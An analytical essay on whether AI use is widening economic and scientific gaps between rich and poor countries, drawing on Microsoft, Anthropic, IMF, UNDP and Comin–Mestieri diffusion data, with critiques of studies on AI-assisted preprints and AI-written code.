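The World Bank's *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (2024) ranked economies by visits to ChatGPT per internet user, using web traffic estimates from the company Semrush. This measure leaves out the third of the world's people who are not reliably online. A few heavy users can also distort the result in very small countries, and Misra and colleagues point out that the top places went to Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis.

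Anthropic publishes figures on Claude use, based on a random sample of a million conversations from one week in November 2025. It works out the country from the user's IP address and discards conversations that came through a VPN. Anthropic (2026) counts conversations rather than people, so one programmer who chats with Claude all day counts as much as dozens of occasional users. The country figures cover only the Claude app, so they would not include a tax office that connected Claude to its own database through the API.

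OpenAI has the most popular consumer AI product outside China, so its records cover more people than Anthropic's. But like Anthropic's, they leave out people who use only other companies' products, and they may count a scientist in Shanghai who reaches ChatGPT through a server in Singapore as a user in Singapore.

Data from American companies miss most of the people who use Chinese models. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China in 2025, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. DeepSeek's use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. A low count of Claude conversations in an African country may therefore mean that people there rarely use AI, or that they use a free Chinese app.

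### Is the gap widening?

Microsoft groups its estimates into the Global North and the Global South. Its report for the second half of 2025 was subtitled "A Widening Digital Divide", and the gap between the two has grown since. The second-quarter figures in the table are from the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), which reported on Microsoft's latest release.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
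|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

From the second half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the gap between the North and the South in the share of people using AI grew from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points, or by almost a fifth. The share rose by 17% in the North and 15% in the South, so someone in the North remained about 1.8 times as likely to use AI. The gap widened while the ratio hardly changed because the two shares started at different levels and grew at about the same rate.

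The gap in percentage points can widen even if the slower group will eventually catch up. For example, use in one country might go from 5% to 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% in successive years, with a neighbour exactly one year behind. When the leader goes from 10% to 20%, the neighbour goes from 5% to 10%, so the gap doubles from 5 points to 10 while the ratio stays at two. When the leader later goes from 80% to 90%, the neighbour goes from 60% to 80%, and the gap halves. A widening gap in points is normal while a technology is new, but the gap would also widen at this stage if use in the South were going to level off at 30%. Four readings over little more than a year are too few to tell whether the South will catch up or level off.

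About two-thirds of the world's AI users live in the countries Microsoft counts as the South, as do about two-thirds of the people who have started using AI since late 2025. This is because roughly four-fifths of working-age people live in those countries, a share implied by Microsoft's worldwide figure of 18.8% for the second quarter.

For nurses in Zambia who look up drug interactions, the rise in the global South's AI use from 13% to 16% matters more than the gap with the North. The gap becomes more important where users compete, as tax offices do with multinational companies.

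### People without internet access

Much of the difference in AI use comes from unequal internet access and digital skills. In Microsoft's figures for early 2026, 90% of people in the North and 66% in the South were online, while 70% in the North and 48% in the South had basic digital skills. Dividing AI use by internet use suggests that about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South use AI. If the South had as much internet access as the North, and new users took up AI at the same rate as people already online there, 21% of its people would use AI instead of 15%, which would close nearly half the gap.

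Misra and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to AI use is access to the internet rather than a lack of demand. Among countries with enough data for their own estimate, the 15 with the lowest internet use had an average of 23% of people online using AI, compared with 20% in the other countries. The share was 34% in Zambia and 33% in Pakistan.

This probably overstates the effect of better connections. The first people to get online in a poor country tend to be richer, better educated and more urban than those who follow, and the researchers expect later users to take up AI more slowly. The percentages also depend on the assumptions about phones and computers. The same method implies that 55% of internet users in Burundi use AI, compared with 46% in Norway. Burundi was not among the 15 because it has a regional estimate, but this implausible result shows that the method can be badly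 wrong where few people are online.

### Income and the use of Claude

Anthropic compares countries with a usage index, which divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A country with a value of 1 uses Claude at the world average rate per working-age person, and Denmark, at 2.1, uses it at about twice that rate. The index is relative, so no country's value would change if Claude use tripled everywhere.

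People in richer countries use Claude more. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that a country with 1% more output per person had about 0.7% more use per person, and it got the same result from the November data. Use per person is therefore proportional to output per person raised to the power of 0.7. A country with half the output per person of another would have 62% of its use per person, and one with a tenth would have about a fifth. Use falls less steeply than output, so the country with a tenth of the output per person would use Claude about twice as much relative to its output.

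The 0.7 figure describes differences between countries, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if one of them got richer. Richer countries also have better schools, faster connections and more office jobs, and Anthropic says it can't tell which of these drives use.

Anthropic found no sign that low-use countries were catching up or that high-use countries were pulling away between August and November 2025. This fits Microsoft's data better than talk of a widening divide suggests, because Anthropic's index measures relative differences and Microsoft's ratio was also stable. Within the United States, by contrast, use evened out fast enough that all states would reach the same level in two to five years if the pace held, though that forecast rests on only three months of change.

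### India, second and 101st

India accounted for 5.8% of Claude use in November 2025, more than any country except the United States, but Anthropic ranks it 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person. India's total is high because its population is large, and its use per person is about what would be expected from its income.

The national average also doesn't show who uses Claude in India. Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi, which include the country's main technology centres, accounted for 52% of Indian use. Software work made up 45% of the tasks, the highest share in the world. A programmer in Bangalore may well use Claude as much as one in Boston, and a district official in Bihar may not use it at all.

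India looks less far behind in the other large dataset, which comes from Microsoft. Misra and colleagues estimated that 14% of working-age Indians used AI in the first half of 2025, close to the world average of 15%. Indians may prefer other products to Claude. OpenAI began to give away a year of its cheaper ChatGPT plan in India in the same month that Anthropic took its sample, which gave people there a good reason not to use Claude. Microsoft also counts users, while Anthropic measures the amount of use. Someone who asks ChatGPT two questions a week can count fully as an AI user in Microsoft's data, but a similar Claude user adds almost nothing to Anthropic's total.

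### Does income matter in the middle?

Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed Anthropic's data and argued that income predicts AI use poorly in middle-income countries. Strauss split 114 countries into three equal groups by income. Among the poorest countries, 1% more income went with 0.76% more use, compared with 0.44% in the middle group and 0.63% among the richest. Income explained about 17% of the differences in use within the middle group, according to Strauss's companion essay, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026). Strauss concluded that middle-income countries such as Brazil, Mexico and Thailand adopt more AI than their wealth would predict and needn't wait to get richer, because education, infrastructure and regulation may matter more.

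This result comes partly from dividing countries into groups by income. Income will explain less within any group of countries with similar incomes, just as height predicts weight less well among men of similar height. The middle group ranges from South Africa to Poland, where income is about four times as high. Under Anthropic's estimate, Poland would use 2.7 times as much Claude per person as South Africa, and under Strauss's, 1.9 times as much. Differences in language, industry or the popularity of ChatGPT could easily outweigh either effect.

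The estimates are also too imprecise to show that the middle group is different. When Strauss used a method that lets the relation vary between groups, the range of plausible values was 0.33 to 0.74, which includes both 0.44 and the 0.69 that Strauss gets for all countries together. A flatter line within the group means only that its richer countries are less far ahead of its poorer ones in AI use, not that these countries use more AI than expected for their income.

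Strauss stresses that much of the world's population lives in middle-income countries, but here India and Indonesia are in the low-income group and China is missing. The complaint that Anthropic should have excluded the Seychelles, an extreme outlier, seems to be a misunderstanding, since Anthropic says it left the country out of all its geographic analyses because of abusive traffic. Strauss's own growth figures also fit badly with the optimism about middle-income countries. From August to November 2025, Claude use grew by 14% in the typical middle-income country, compared with 26% in the typical high-income country and 22% in the typical low-income country.

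Still, Strauss is right that income leaves a lot unexplained, and Microsoft's data give stronger examples than Anthropic's. In the first half of 2025, 25% of working-age people in Jordan used AI, compared with 27% in Germany, though Germany's output per person was twelve times as high. In Armenia, which is richer than Jordan, only 6% did. South Korea's share rose from 26% to 37% in less than a year without a comparable change in its income. Microsoft credits new government policies, models that had become much better at Korean, and a craze for pictures in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli, which led millions to try ChatGPT for the first time. Microsoft can't say how much each contributed.

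Strauss is also right to object to drawing conclusions about living standards from these figures. The *Financial Times* reported that rich countries' greater use of AI risked deepening inequality. This prediction may be correct, but Anthropic's data on use can't establish it, because Anthropic measured neither productivity nor wages in any country.

### What people use the models for

Two countries with the same number of AI users can use it for very different purposes. Coursework makes up a larger share of Claude conversations in poorer countries, and personal use a larger share in richer ones, as with Microsoft's Copilot. Software is the most common use everywhere, but its share falls as income rises and use spreads into teaching, office work, design and the natural and social sciences. Anthropic calls this pattern noisy, but if it holds, the gap between countries is wider in scientific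 use than in overall use, because poorer countries have fewer conversations and a smaller share of them concern science.

People in countries that use Claude less hand over whole tasks more often, while those in high-use countries more often work through tasks with it, asking for explanations or revising a draft together. The difference remains after Anthropic adjusts for the kinds of task. Early users in low-use countries could be more confident, or they could have less time or knowledge to check the work. Handing over a task saves more labour than discussing it, so this isn't necessarily bad for a short-staffed ministry, but wrong answers may go unnoticed.

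Heavy, sophisticated use also occurs in poorer countries. India has the largest share of software work, followed by Vietnam and Egypt. Indian users brought tasks that would take a person 3.8 hours without help, compared with 3.1 hours worldwide, and were more likely to ask for something they couldn't have done alone. But where few people use a product, many of them are likely to be programmers or other specialists. As more people join, average use may well become less advanced, even though the country will benefit from the wider use.

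Anthropic calculates that Claude makes Indian users 15 times as fast at their tasks, compared with 12 times for users worldwide. Both figures are rough because Claude itself estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. They also don't account for failed tasks or the time spent checking results.

How much users benefit from AI also seems to depend on the level of their questions. Anthropic had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each request and each answer. Across 117 countries, the average levels of requests and answers had a correlation of 0.925, where 1 is a perfect match. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that users' skill in asking determines what they get. But much of the correlation would arise anyway, because a question about protein folding needs a more technical answer than one about a recipe. Still, if Anthropic is even partly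 right, an analyst with a good degree will get more from the same subscription than a colleague without one, and countries with equal numbers of users will not necessarily benefit equally.

Government and university use is the hardest to see in these figures. Work accounts for 74% of use on Anthropic's API and 46% in its app, but the company's country comparisons cover only the app. Microsoft's method gives the same weight to a finance ministry economist who builds a budget model with AI and a teenager who asks it for song lyrics.

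## What earlier technologies show about gaps between countries

Older technologies have been in use long enough to show whether poorer countries catch up with richer ones or level off well below them. Figures on AI use cover little more than a year, which is too short to show either. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, followed 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the cotton-spinning machines of 1779 to the internet, which they date to 1983. They found that poor countries now get new technologies almost as early as rich ones, but that the gap in how much the two groups use them has widened.

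### Lag and intensity

The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. Intensity of use is how widely and heavily the country uses the technology once it has arrived. Comin and Mestieri inferred both from the curve of a technology's spread, such as the growth in telephone lines, because the records often begin years after the technology arrived. Without the terms for wages and general conditions in each country, their equation is:

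log *U* = log *Y* + *b* × [log *I* + 0.3 × log(*t* − *τ* − *D*)] + trend

*U* is the amount of the technology in use in year *t*, *Y* is the country's total income, *I* is the intensity of use, *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag, so *t* − *τ* − *D* is the number of years since the technology arrived. The number *b* and the trend vary by technology but not by country.

The curve flattens over time because the number of years since the technology arrived doubles between the fifth and tenth years but grows by only a tenth between the fiftieth and fifty-fifth. A country whose curve is still flattening quickly must have adopted the technology recently, so *D* can be estimated from how quickly the curve flattens. A higher *I* lifts the whole curve without changing its shape. The equation also accounts for income, so a country doesn't count as a low-intensity user merely because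 it can afford less.

Comin and Mestieri found that the gap between "Western" countries and the rest of the world narrowed in how soon new technologies arrived but widened in how intensively they were used. They compared 17 Western countries, including Japan, with the rest of the world, using the 1,189 of 1,841 country-technology combinations for which they could plausibly and precisely estimate how long the technology took to arrive. On their trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 took 37 years to reach Western countries and 79 years to reach the others, while one invented in 1983 took 11 and 14 years. Over the same period, intensity of use outside the West fell from 55% of the Western level to 24%.

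A technology's date of invention explains only 11% of the variation in how intensively countries outside the West used it. When Western countries are included, average intensity of use was 27% of the Western level for cars and 24% for harvesters, but 48% for mobile phones and 55% for personal computers. The gap was widest for the heavy machines of around 1900 and narrower for some electronics.

### A late start and a low ceiling

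Suppose government analysts in two countries adopt the same AI tool. In the first country, adoption starts immediately and levels off at 60% of analysts. In the second, it starts two years later and levels off at 20%. Both countries follow the same S-shaped curve, reaching half their final level five years after adoption starts and 95% of that level after eight. The table also shows what would happen if the second country had started immediately, or if its adoption had levelled off at 60%.

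| Year | Early country | Late country | Late country, if it had started at once | Late country, if its ceiling were 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 0.4% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 30% | 2% | 10% | 7% |
| 7 | 53% | 10% | 18% | 30% |
| 10 | 60% | 19% | 20% | 57% |
| 15 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

In year five, the late country would gain more from an earlier start than from a higher ceiling. By year ten, an earlier start would add 1 percentage point, while a higher ceiling would add 38. The delay is a one-time loss of two years of use, while the low ceiling lowers the country's maximum use by 40 points for as long as it lasts.

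The late start stops mattering in this example because the tool never changes. If the tool keeps improving and the late country always gets each new version two years after the early one, the late country stays behind, and the size of its disadvantage depends on how fast the tool improves.

### How much of the income gap technology explains

In 1820 average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. Comin and Mestieri put their estimated trends into a model of the world economy to see how much of this divergence they could reproduce. In the long run, the ratio of incomes in the model is:

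income ratio = e^(*g* × *L*) × (1/*R*)^1.43

Here *g* is the yearly growth of income at the technological frontier, *L* is the number of extra years that non-Western countries wait for a technology, and *R* is their intensity of use relative to the West. Before the Industrial Revolution, income grew by about 0.2% a year, so the 42 extra years that non-Western countries waited made Western countries only 9% richer than them. Non-Western countries' lower intensity of use made Western countries 2.4 times as rich. Once growth rose to 2% a year, the same wait made Western countries 2.3 times as rich. The lags then shrank, and at the 1983 values the extra wait makes Western countries about 7% richer, while the difference in intensity makes them more than seven times as rich.

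Economies take many decades to reach these long-run ratios, so Comin and Mestieri also simulated the path. They attribute about half of the nineteenth century's divergence to adoption lags and half to intensity, and the twentieth century's to intensity alone. If intensity had stayed at its early level, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820. Shrinking lags limited the growth of the simulated gap between 1820 and 2000 to 2.95-fold, compared with 3.5-fold without them.

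The share of the whole divergence that the model explains depends on the version of the paper. Comin and Mestieri's 2013 working paper put it at 80%. The 2017 version gives about 75%, because the simulated gap grew 2.95-fold and the real one 3.9-fold. The difference may be mostly due to how the share was calculated, since the 2017 simulation also produces 80% of the difference in yearly growth rates (0.60 of 0.75 percentage points). The 2017 version assumes that demand for a technology is 1% higher in a country that is 1% richer. When Comin and Mestieri estimated this response from the data instead, the share fell to 67%. In the abstract of the 2018 journal article, they give no percentage and write only that the simulated path "resembles" the real one.

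*I* captures everything that affects the use of one technology in one country, including bad roads, taxes and powerful opponents. The study measures how much those obstacles mattered together but doesn't identify them, so these percentages don't show that more technology would have closed the gap.

### Why some countries use the same technology more

Buying a technology is often easier than changing the work around it. When American factories first electrified, many replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged them in the order of the work. In a 1990 article comparing the dynamo with the computer, the economic historian Paul David dated those gains to the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

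Computers also took time to raise productivity. An office that moved its paper forms onto computers but still required every stamp and signature saved little. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, cite estimates that information technology accounted for 30–50% of labour productivity growth in advanced economies in the 1990s and early 2000s. That was about two decades or more after the first personal computers. They add that productivity can slow at first while an economy adjusts, as it did during the change from steam to electricity.

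A delay of this kind affects every country, so it doesn't by itself explain why some remain at a low level. Comin and Mestieri examined whether the technologies themselves could explain this, but found no sign that later ones needed more capital or that it mattered whether a technology's products could be traded internationally. Differences between countries don't easily explain it either, because geography has stayed the same and the quality of political institutions has become more similar.

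In *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, Comin conjectures that differences in knowledge cause these gaps, because people learn to use a technology partly by working with the one before it. Countries that adopted earlier technologies early would therefore find more uses for each new one. Comin and Mestieri found that countries ahead in a sector around 1500 set up schools to teach its skills and later had an advantage in adopting newer technologies in that sector.

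### Mobile phones and their limits

Poor countries sometimes skip a stage of technology, which economists call leapfrogging. Mobile phones are the best example. Countries with few telephone lines could put up masts instead of running a cable to every house. In Kenya, the M-Pesa service then let people send, save and borrow money by phone without a bank branch. Cerutti and colleagues point out that Apple Pay and Google Wallet, by contrast, rely on bank accounts and cards that their customers already have. M-Pesa's popularity also led to better network coverage and new financial start-ups.

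Comin thinks such cases are exceptional, because most companies need experience with an older technology to find a profitable use for a new one. Rich countries also found many uses for mobile phones, so even this success left a gap in how intensively countries used them. But Comin and Mestieri could estimate the level at which each country's use would level off before use reached it. Such early estimates can be too low, especially if the technology becomes much cheaper.

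*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the study to 31 technologies for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. On average, developing economies still used them only 53% as intensively as advanced ones, but the gap had begun to close for technologies that appeared after 2000, including 3G and 4G mobile networks and wind power. WIPO also reports that Asia overtook advanced economies in the use of some technologies, while Africa generally had the widest gaps. It cautions that the newer technologies may be cheaper and easier to spread, and that its list is incomplete.

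A phone is also unusually easy to use. It can replace a cable or a trip to the bank without anyone reorganising an office. By contrast, the United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) reports that many of the laptops that the One Laptop per Child programme gave to schoolchildren went unused or were misused because the schools lacked trained teachers, good local material and reliable internet connections.

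### How well the comparison fits AI

People in virtually every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release, according to WIPO, so AI has almost no adoption lag in the usual sense. If AI follows the pattern of earlier technologies, the lasting differences between countries will be in how intensively they use it. The share of people who use AI in the Global South is a little over half the share in the North, which is close to the 53% that Fink and colleagues found for earlier technologies. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the AI figure isn't adjusted for income and is still changing.

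AI may well spread more evenly than tractors did, because it runs on phones, computers and networks that people already have, and many services are free. WIPO thinks its use may converge across countries for this reason, as use of 3G and 4G did. AI can also supply some of the knowledge that Comin believes is missing. Unlike a steam engine, a model can suggest how its users might reorganise their work, such as how a tax office keeps its records, and help write the software. Much of the knowledge that comes from experience is harder for AI to supply. An inspector may know which local firms keep two sets of books, but a model would have that information only if the inspector provided it.

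The comparison with mobile networks could also mislead. Most people need only one or two phone subscriptions, so rich countries reach a limit and others can catch up. AI use has no such limit, because a rich ministry where every analyst already uses AI can still give each of them a hundred agents. Two countries could therefore have the same share of people using AI but use very different amounts of it.

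Access to AI is also easier to take away. A factory that had bought a steam engine could keep running it whatever the exporting country's government decided, but Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide in an evening. In the example above, use in the late country could fall from 19% to zero in year ten. Open-weight models that run on a country's own computers reduce this risk.

Finally, AI can speed up its own development, because developers use it to write code and do research for the next models. That could make adoption lags a large source of income gaps between countries again. In Comin and Mestieri's formula, a two-year lag makes the leaders 4% richer when growth is 2% a year. If AI raised the leaders' growth to an illustrative 20% a year, the same lag would make them almost 50% richer. A three-month lag, which is about how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones,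 would make them 5% richer.

### The IMF's model

Cerutti and colleagues estimated how much AI would add to the output of different groups of countries over ten years. They start with a gain in productivity for the United States and scale it for each group:

productivity gain = US gain × (preparedness × exposure, relative to the US) × access

Preparedness comes from an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Exposure is the share of workers in occupations whose tasks overlap most with what AI can do. Access is 1 if a country can get the technology freely and less than 1 if it can't.

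Preparedness is 0.77 in the United States and 0.35 in low-income countries. In services that countries mostly don't trade, such as schools, hospitals and government, exposure is 0.67 in the United States and 0.47 in low-income countries. Multiplying preparedness by exposure gives 0.52 and 0.16, so low-income countries get about 32% of the American productivity gain in these services. Cerutti and colleagues then run the gains through a model of trade, investment and government policy. The table shows how much higher output would be after ten years with AI than without it, if every country had full access.

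| Group | Small AI effect | Large AI effect |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging markets in Asia, plus Russia and others | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Rest of the world | 0.7% | 2.2% |

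According to the paper's abstract, advanced economies could gain more than twice as much as low-income countries, but in these results the United States gains about twice as much and the other rich groups gain 1.6 to 1.7 times as much. Even with the large effect, the American lead over low-income countries would grow by about 0.26% a year. That is roughly a third of the average difference in growth between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000.

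Limited access would widen the gap. In one scenario, Cerutti and colleagues set access at 0.5 for low-income countries and for emerging markets other than China. Those countries' gains fell by about 1 percentage point on average, and the United States gained more than three times as much as low-income countries. In another scenario, each poorer country became as well prepared as the best in its group, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Low-income countries' preparedness rose from 0.38 to 0.48. By the paper's formula, a country that made this improvement but lost half its access would get 37% less productivity growth from AI than if neither had changed.

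The inputs largely determine these results. Cerutti and colleagues assume that poorly prepared countries gain less, so their model can't test whether that is true. They also assume the value of 0.5 for limited access. Exposure is based on the jobs that exist today, so for a country with few doctors, the model counts little of the benefit of AI that gives medical advice to people who have no doctor. The model therefore leaves out the main way AI could help poor countries catch up, although Cerutti and colleagues say in their discussion that leapfrogging "cannot be dismissed". The model also leaves out the difficulty of reorganising companies, which probably makes the forecast too optimistic for all countries in the early years.

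The size of the gains is just as uncertain. The paper assumes that AI will raise American productivity by 1.5% or 4.3% over ten years. It cites other estimates from 0.7% to more than 12%, some of them based on experiments from 2023, before AI agents could do a day's work on their own. A larger effect would mean a larger gap between countries, because the formula multiplies every country's gain by the same American figure.

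### UNDP's forecast

Philip Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, predicted "a new era of rising inequality between countries" after 50 years of convergence, according to Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025). UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* says that AI could add around 2 percentage points to yearly economic growth once it is widely used, about four times the IMF's highest yearly figure for the United States.

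*The Next Great Divergence*, a UNDP report (Schellekens, 2025), describes two ways AI could widen the gaps between countries. Well-prepared countries could gain more from AI. Poorer countries could suffer more from its disruptions because they can't pay to retrain workers, and they could come to depend on foreign systems they can't audit. The IMF's model doesn't cover these harms to poorer countries. But the UNDP report doesn't estimate how much the income gap would grow, so its forecast is harder to check.

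UNDP assumes that existing gaps in skills, internet access and regulation will decide who benefits, unless governments act. It supports this with the history of the Industrial Revolution, including Comin and Mestieri's study. UNDP says there was "almost no income gap" between regions in 1800, but in the data Comin and Mestieri used, Western countries were already 1.9 times as rich as the others in 1820. UNDP also says divergence is not inevitable, and recommends that countries train people first and share computing power and data with their neighbours.

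UNDP and the IMF agree on the direction of change partly because both measure countries' readiness with the IMF's preparedness index. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements study of 56 economies, uses the same index. In *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), the OECD also expects poorer countries to gain less because they have fewer knowledge-intensive services, such as finance and consulting. If AI helps most where such services are missing, all these forecasts could be wrong in the same direction.

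## Effects on scientific research

The growth forecasts assume that poorly prepared countries will gain less from AI. This assumption can be checked in science, because researchers put their names on their papers and much of their code, and usually say where they work.

### Research before language models

Research spending is concentrated in a few countries. NCSES's *Discovery* (2026), from the US government's statistical agency for science, puts global spending on research and development at $3.48 trillion in 2024, adjusted for price differences. China and the United States each spent just over $1 trillion, the European Union 18% of the total and Japan 7%. South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan spent most of the rest, leaving about 7% for all other countries in the data. The data cover only OECD members and some other economies, so the true share of the other countries is somewhat larger.

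Scientific authors are spread more widely across countries than money is. *How a Changing Geography of Research* (Brito Cruz, 2025), a brief from the publisher Elsevier, reports that 60% of scientific articles in 2024 had an author in a low- or middle-income country, up from 7% in 1970. In 2024, 54% had an author in a high-income country, and the shares overlap because some papers had authors in both groups. But the low- and middle-income group includes China, which produced 31% of the world's papers by NCSES's count. High-income countries have about a sixth of the world's people and 46% of its authors, or roughly four times as many authors per person as the rest of the world. In research related to the UN's development goals, Egypt was the only African country among the 30 countries with the most authors.

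A country can catch up in research without AI. *The Geography of Science* analyzed 44 million publications and found that China's share rose from almost nothing in 1980 to 32% in 2022, while the American share fell from 40% to 15%. China gained researchers, and output per researcher also rose. India's yearly output nearly tripled between 2014 and 2024. These trends began long before ChatGPT, so growth in a country's output since 2022 is weak evidence of an effect from AI.

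### When a cheap model is enough

Finding and reading earlier work probably doesn't require an expensive model. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its free search engine, Bing. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared what people arriving from Bing and from Google then opened in a large online preprint archive. Bing users opened books 26% more often than Google users, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and less cited. A free tool therefore seems to have led readers beyond the famous papers. The United Nations panel reports that AI may have cut the work of screening literature by roughly 60% in some research settings. The best models are still better at finding many scattered facts in very long documents.

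Scientists don't need a frontier model for help with writing papers. The studies of AI's effect on papers cover 2023 and early 2024, when models were far weaker than today's free ones. Most scientific papers are in English, the language in which models perform best. Cheap models can also write the short programs that scientists use to clean data or draw graphs.

The choice of model matters more when an agent runs a whole analysis. GPT-6 Astra completed nearly twice as many computer-based research tasks as the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. A malaria laboratory could still use Kimi by splitting the analysis into steps and checking each one, but someone who knows how to do the work would have to spend time on this.

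Cheap models are the worst substitute for frontier models when the goal is to find new results. In mathematics and computer science, some of the most striking results of late 2026 came from models that nobody can buy. In experimental science, even the best model can only suggest what to test. The UN panel reports that "self-driving" laboratories, where AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out, have sped up the production of data on new materials more than tenfold. A university that subscribes to an AI model but doesn't have the robots can't get that gain.

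### More papers from scientists who write in a second language

The main evidence that AI narrows gaps in science also comes from Kusumegi and colleagues. They studied 2.1 million preprints posted from January 2018 to June 2024 in three archives, which mainly cover physics and mathematics, biology, and the social sciences.

To identify AI users, the researchers, like Bao and colleagues, compared older abstracts with AI-rewritten versions and used the differences in word frequencies to estimate how much of each later abstract came from AI. Once one of a scientist's abstracts passed a set threshold, they counted that scientist as an AI user from that month on. They then compared users' output before and after that month with the output of similar scientists who showed no signs of use.

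After adoption, output was 36% higher in the physics and mathematics archive, 53% higher in biology and 60% higher in the social sciences. The researchers then used names and institutions to guess who was a native English speaker.

| Archive | Asian names, Asian institutions | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and mathematics | 43.0% | 23.7% |
| Social sciences | 88.9% | 46.2% |

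In biology, the gain for scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions was 89.3%. Scientists with Asian names in countries such as the United States and Britain also gained a lot, and biology was the only field where their gain was clearly smaller than that of scientists in Asia. This fits the idea that AI removes a disadvantage of writing in a second language, wherever the writer lives. Kusumegi and colleagues expect AI to shift scientific production towards countries where English is not the native language.

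### A problem with the starting date

Some or all of the estimated gains may not be real. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) shows that the rule for dating AI adoption creates an apparent increase in output even if AI has no effect.

Suppose a scientist posts an average of one paper a month, and the program flags each paper with a probability of 20%. A month with one paper has a 20% chance of containing a flagged one, while a month with four has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴), so adoption tends to fall in a busy month. The month before adoption tends to be quiet, because a flagged paper in that month would have made the adoption date earlier. In the simplest version of the model, the scientist averages 0.8 papers in that month and one paper in each month after adoption. The comparison gives a gain of 25%, although the scientist's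 habits never changed. In general, the false gain is 1/(1 − *p*) − 1, where *p* is the chance that the program flags a paper.

Renault and colleagues tested this on the physics and mathematics archive. Their version of the original study found an average gain in output of about 43%. Replacing the AI detector with a search for abstracts containing "data", "paper" or "find" gave about 45%, and flagging papers at random gave about 35%. When they ran the AI detector on papers from before ChatGPT existed, output still appeared to rise by about 12%.

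The same flaw could explain the difference between groups. The formula gives a false gain of about 23% for a group with 19% of its papers flagged, and about 43% for a group with 30% flagged. These figures are nearly the same as the gains in the physics and mathematics row of the table. Flag rates probably differed between groups, since Bao and colleagues found more ChatGPT use in preprints from China than in those from countries with legal access.

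The figures can't support a claim that AI is closing the gap between countries. AI may still help scientists write more, and Renault and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Kusumegi and colleagues had warned that their study could not establish cause and effect, and that scientists might start using AI when they were publishing more anyway.

### More papers or better ones

Kusumegi and colleagues also examined the quality of the additional papers. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and checked which preprints had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

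Impressive prose is no longer a sign of careful work, because a model can produce it for anyone. AI-assisted papers are not necessarily worse on average. Bao and colleagues found that preprints with signs of ChatGPT use got more views and downloads, but they were not cited more and did not appear in better journals.

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can't judge a paper by its prose may rely more on the author's reputation and university. That would hurt an unknown laboratory in Blantyre much more than one at Harvard, and could cancel part of the benefit the Blantyre scientists got from using AI to improve their English.

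The extra volume also makes paper counts a worse measure of what a country knows. NCSES cites an estimate that the output of paper mills, which write fraudulent articles and sell authorship of them, doubles every 18 months. A country could use AI to publish twice as much and have no more findings that its health ministry can trust. The additional papers also need checking, and countries with few specialists have few people who can review them.

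### AI-written code in six countries

The best evidence that AI use differs between countries comes from programming. Daniotti et al. (2026) estimated how much of the code in public GitHub projects was written by AI. They collected Python functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) that people had written in 2018, before capable AI models existed. One model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. The researchers used these pairs to train a program to tell human code from AI code, then ran it on 5 million functions by about 160,000 programmers.

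By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China, according to Heise's *AI in software dev*. An earlier version of the study, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), had slightly higher figures for the United States and India. The American share was 5% in 2022, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*. The American lead was shrinking by the end of 2024, and India was catching up fast.

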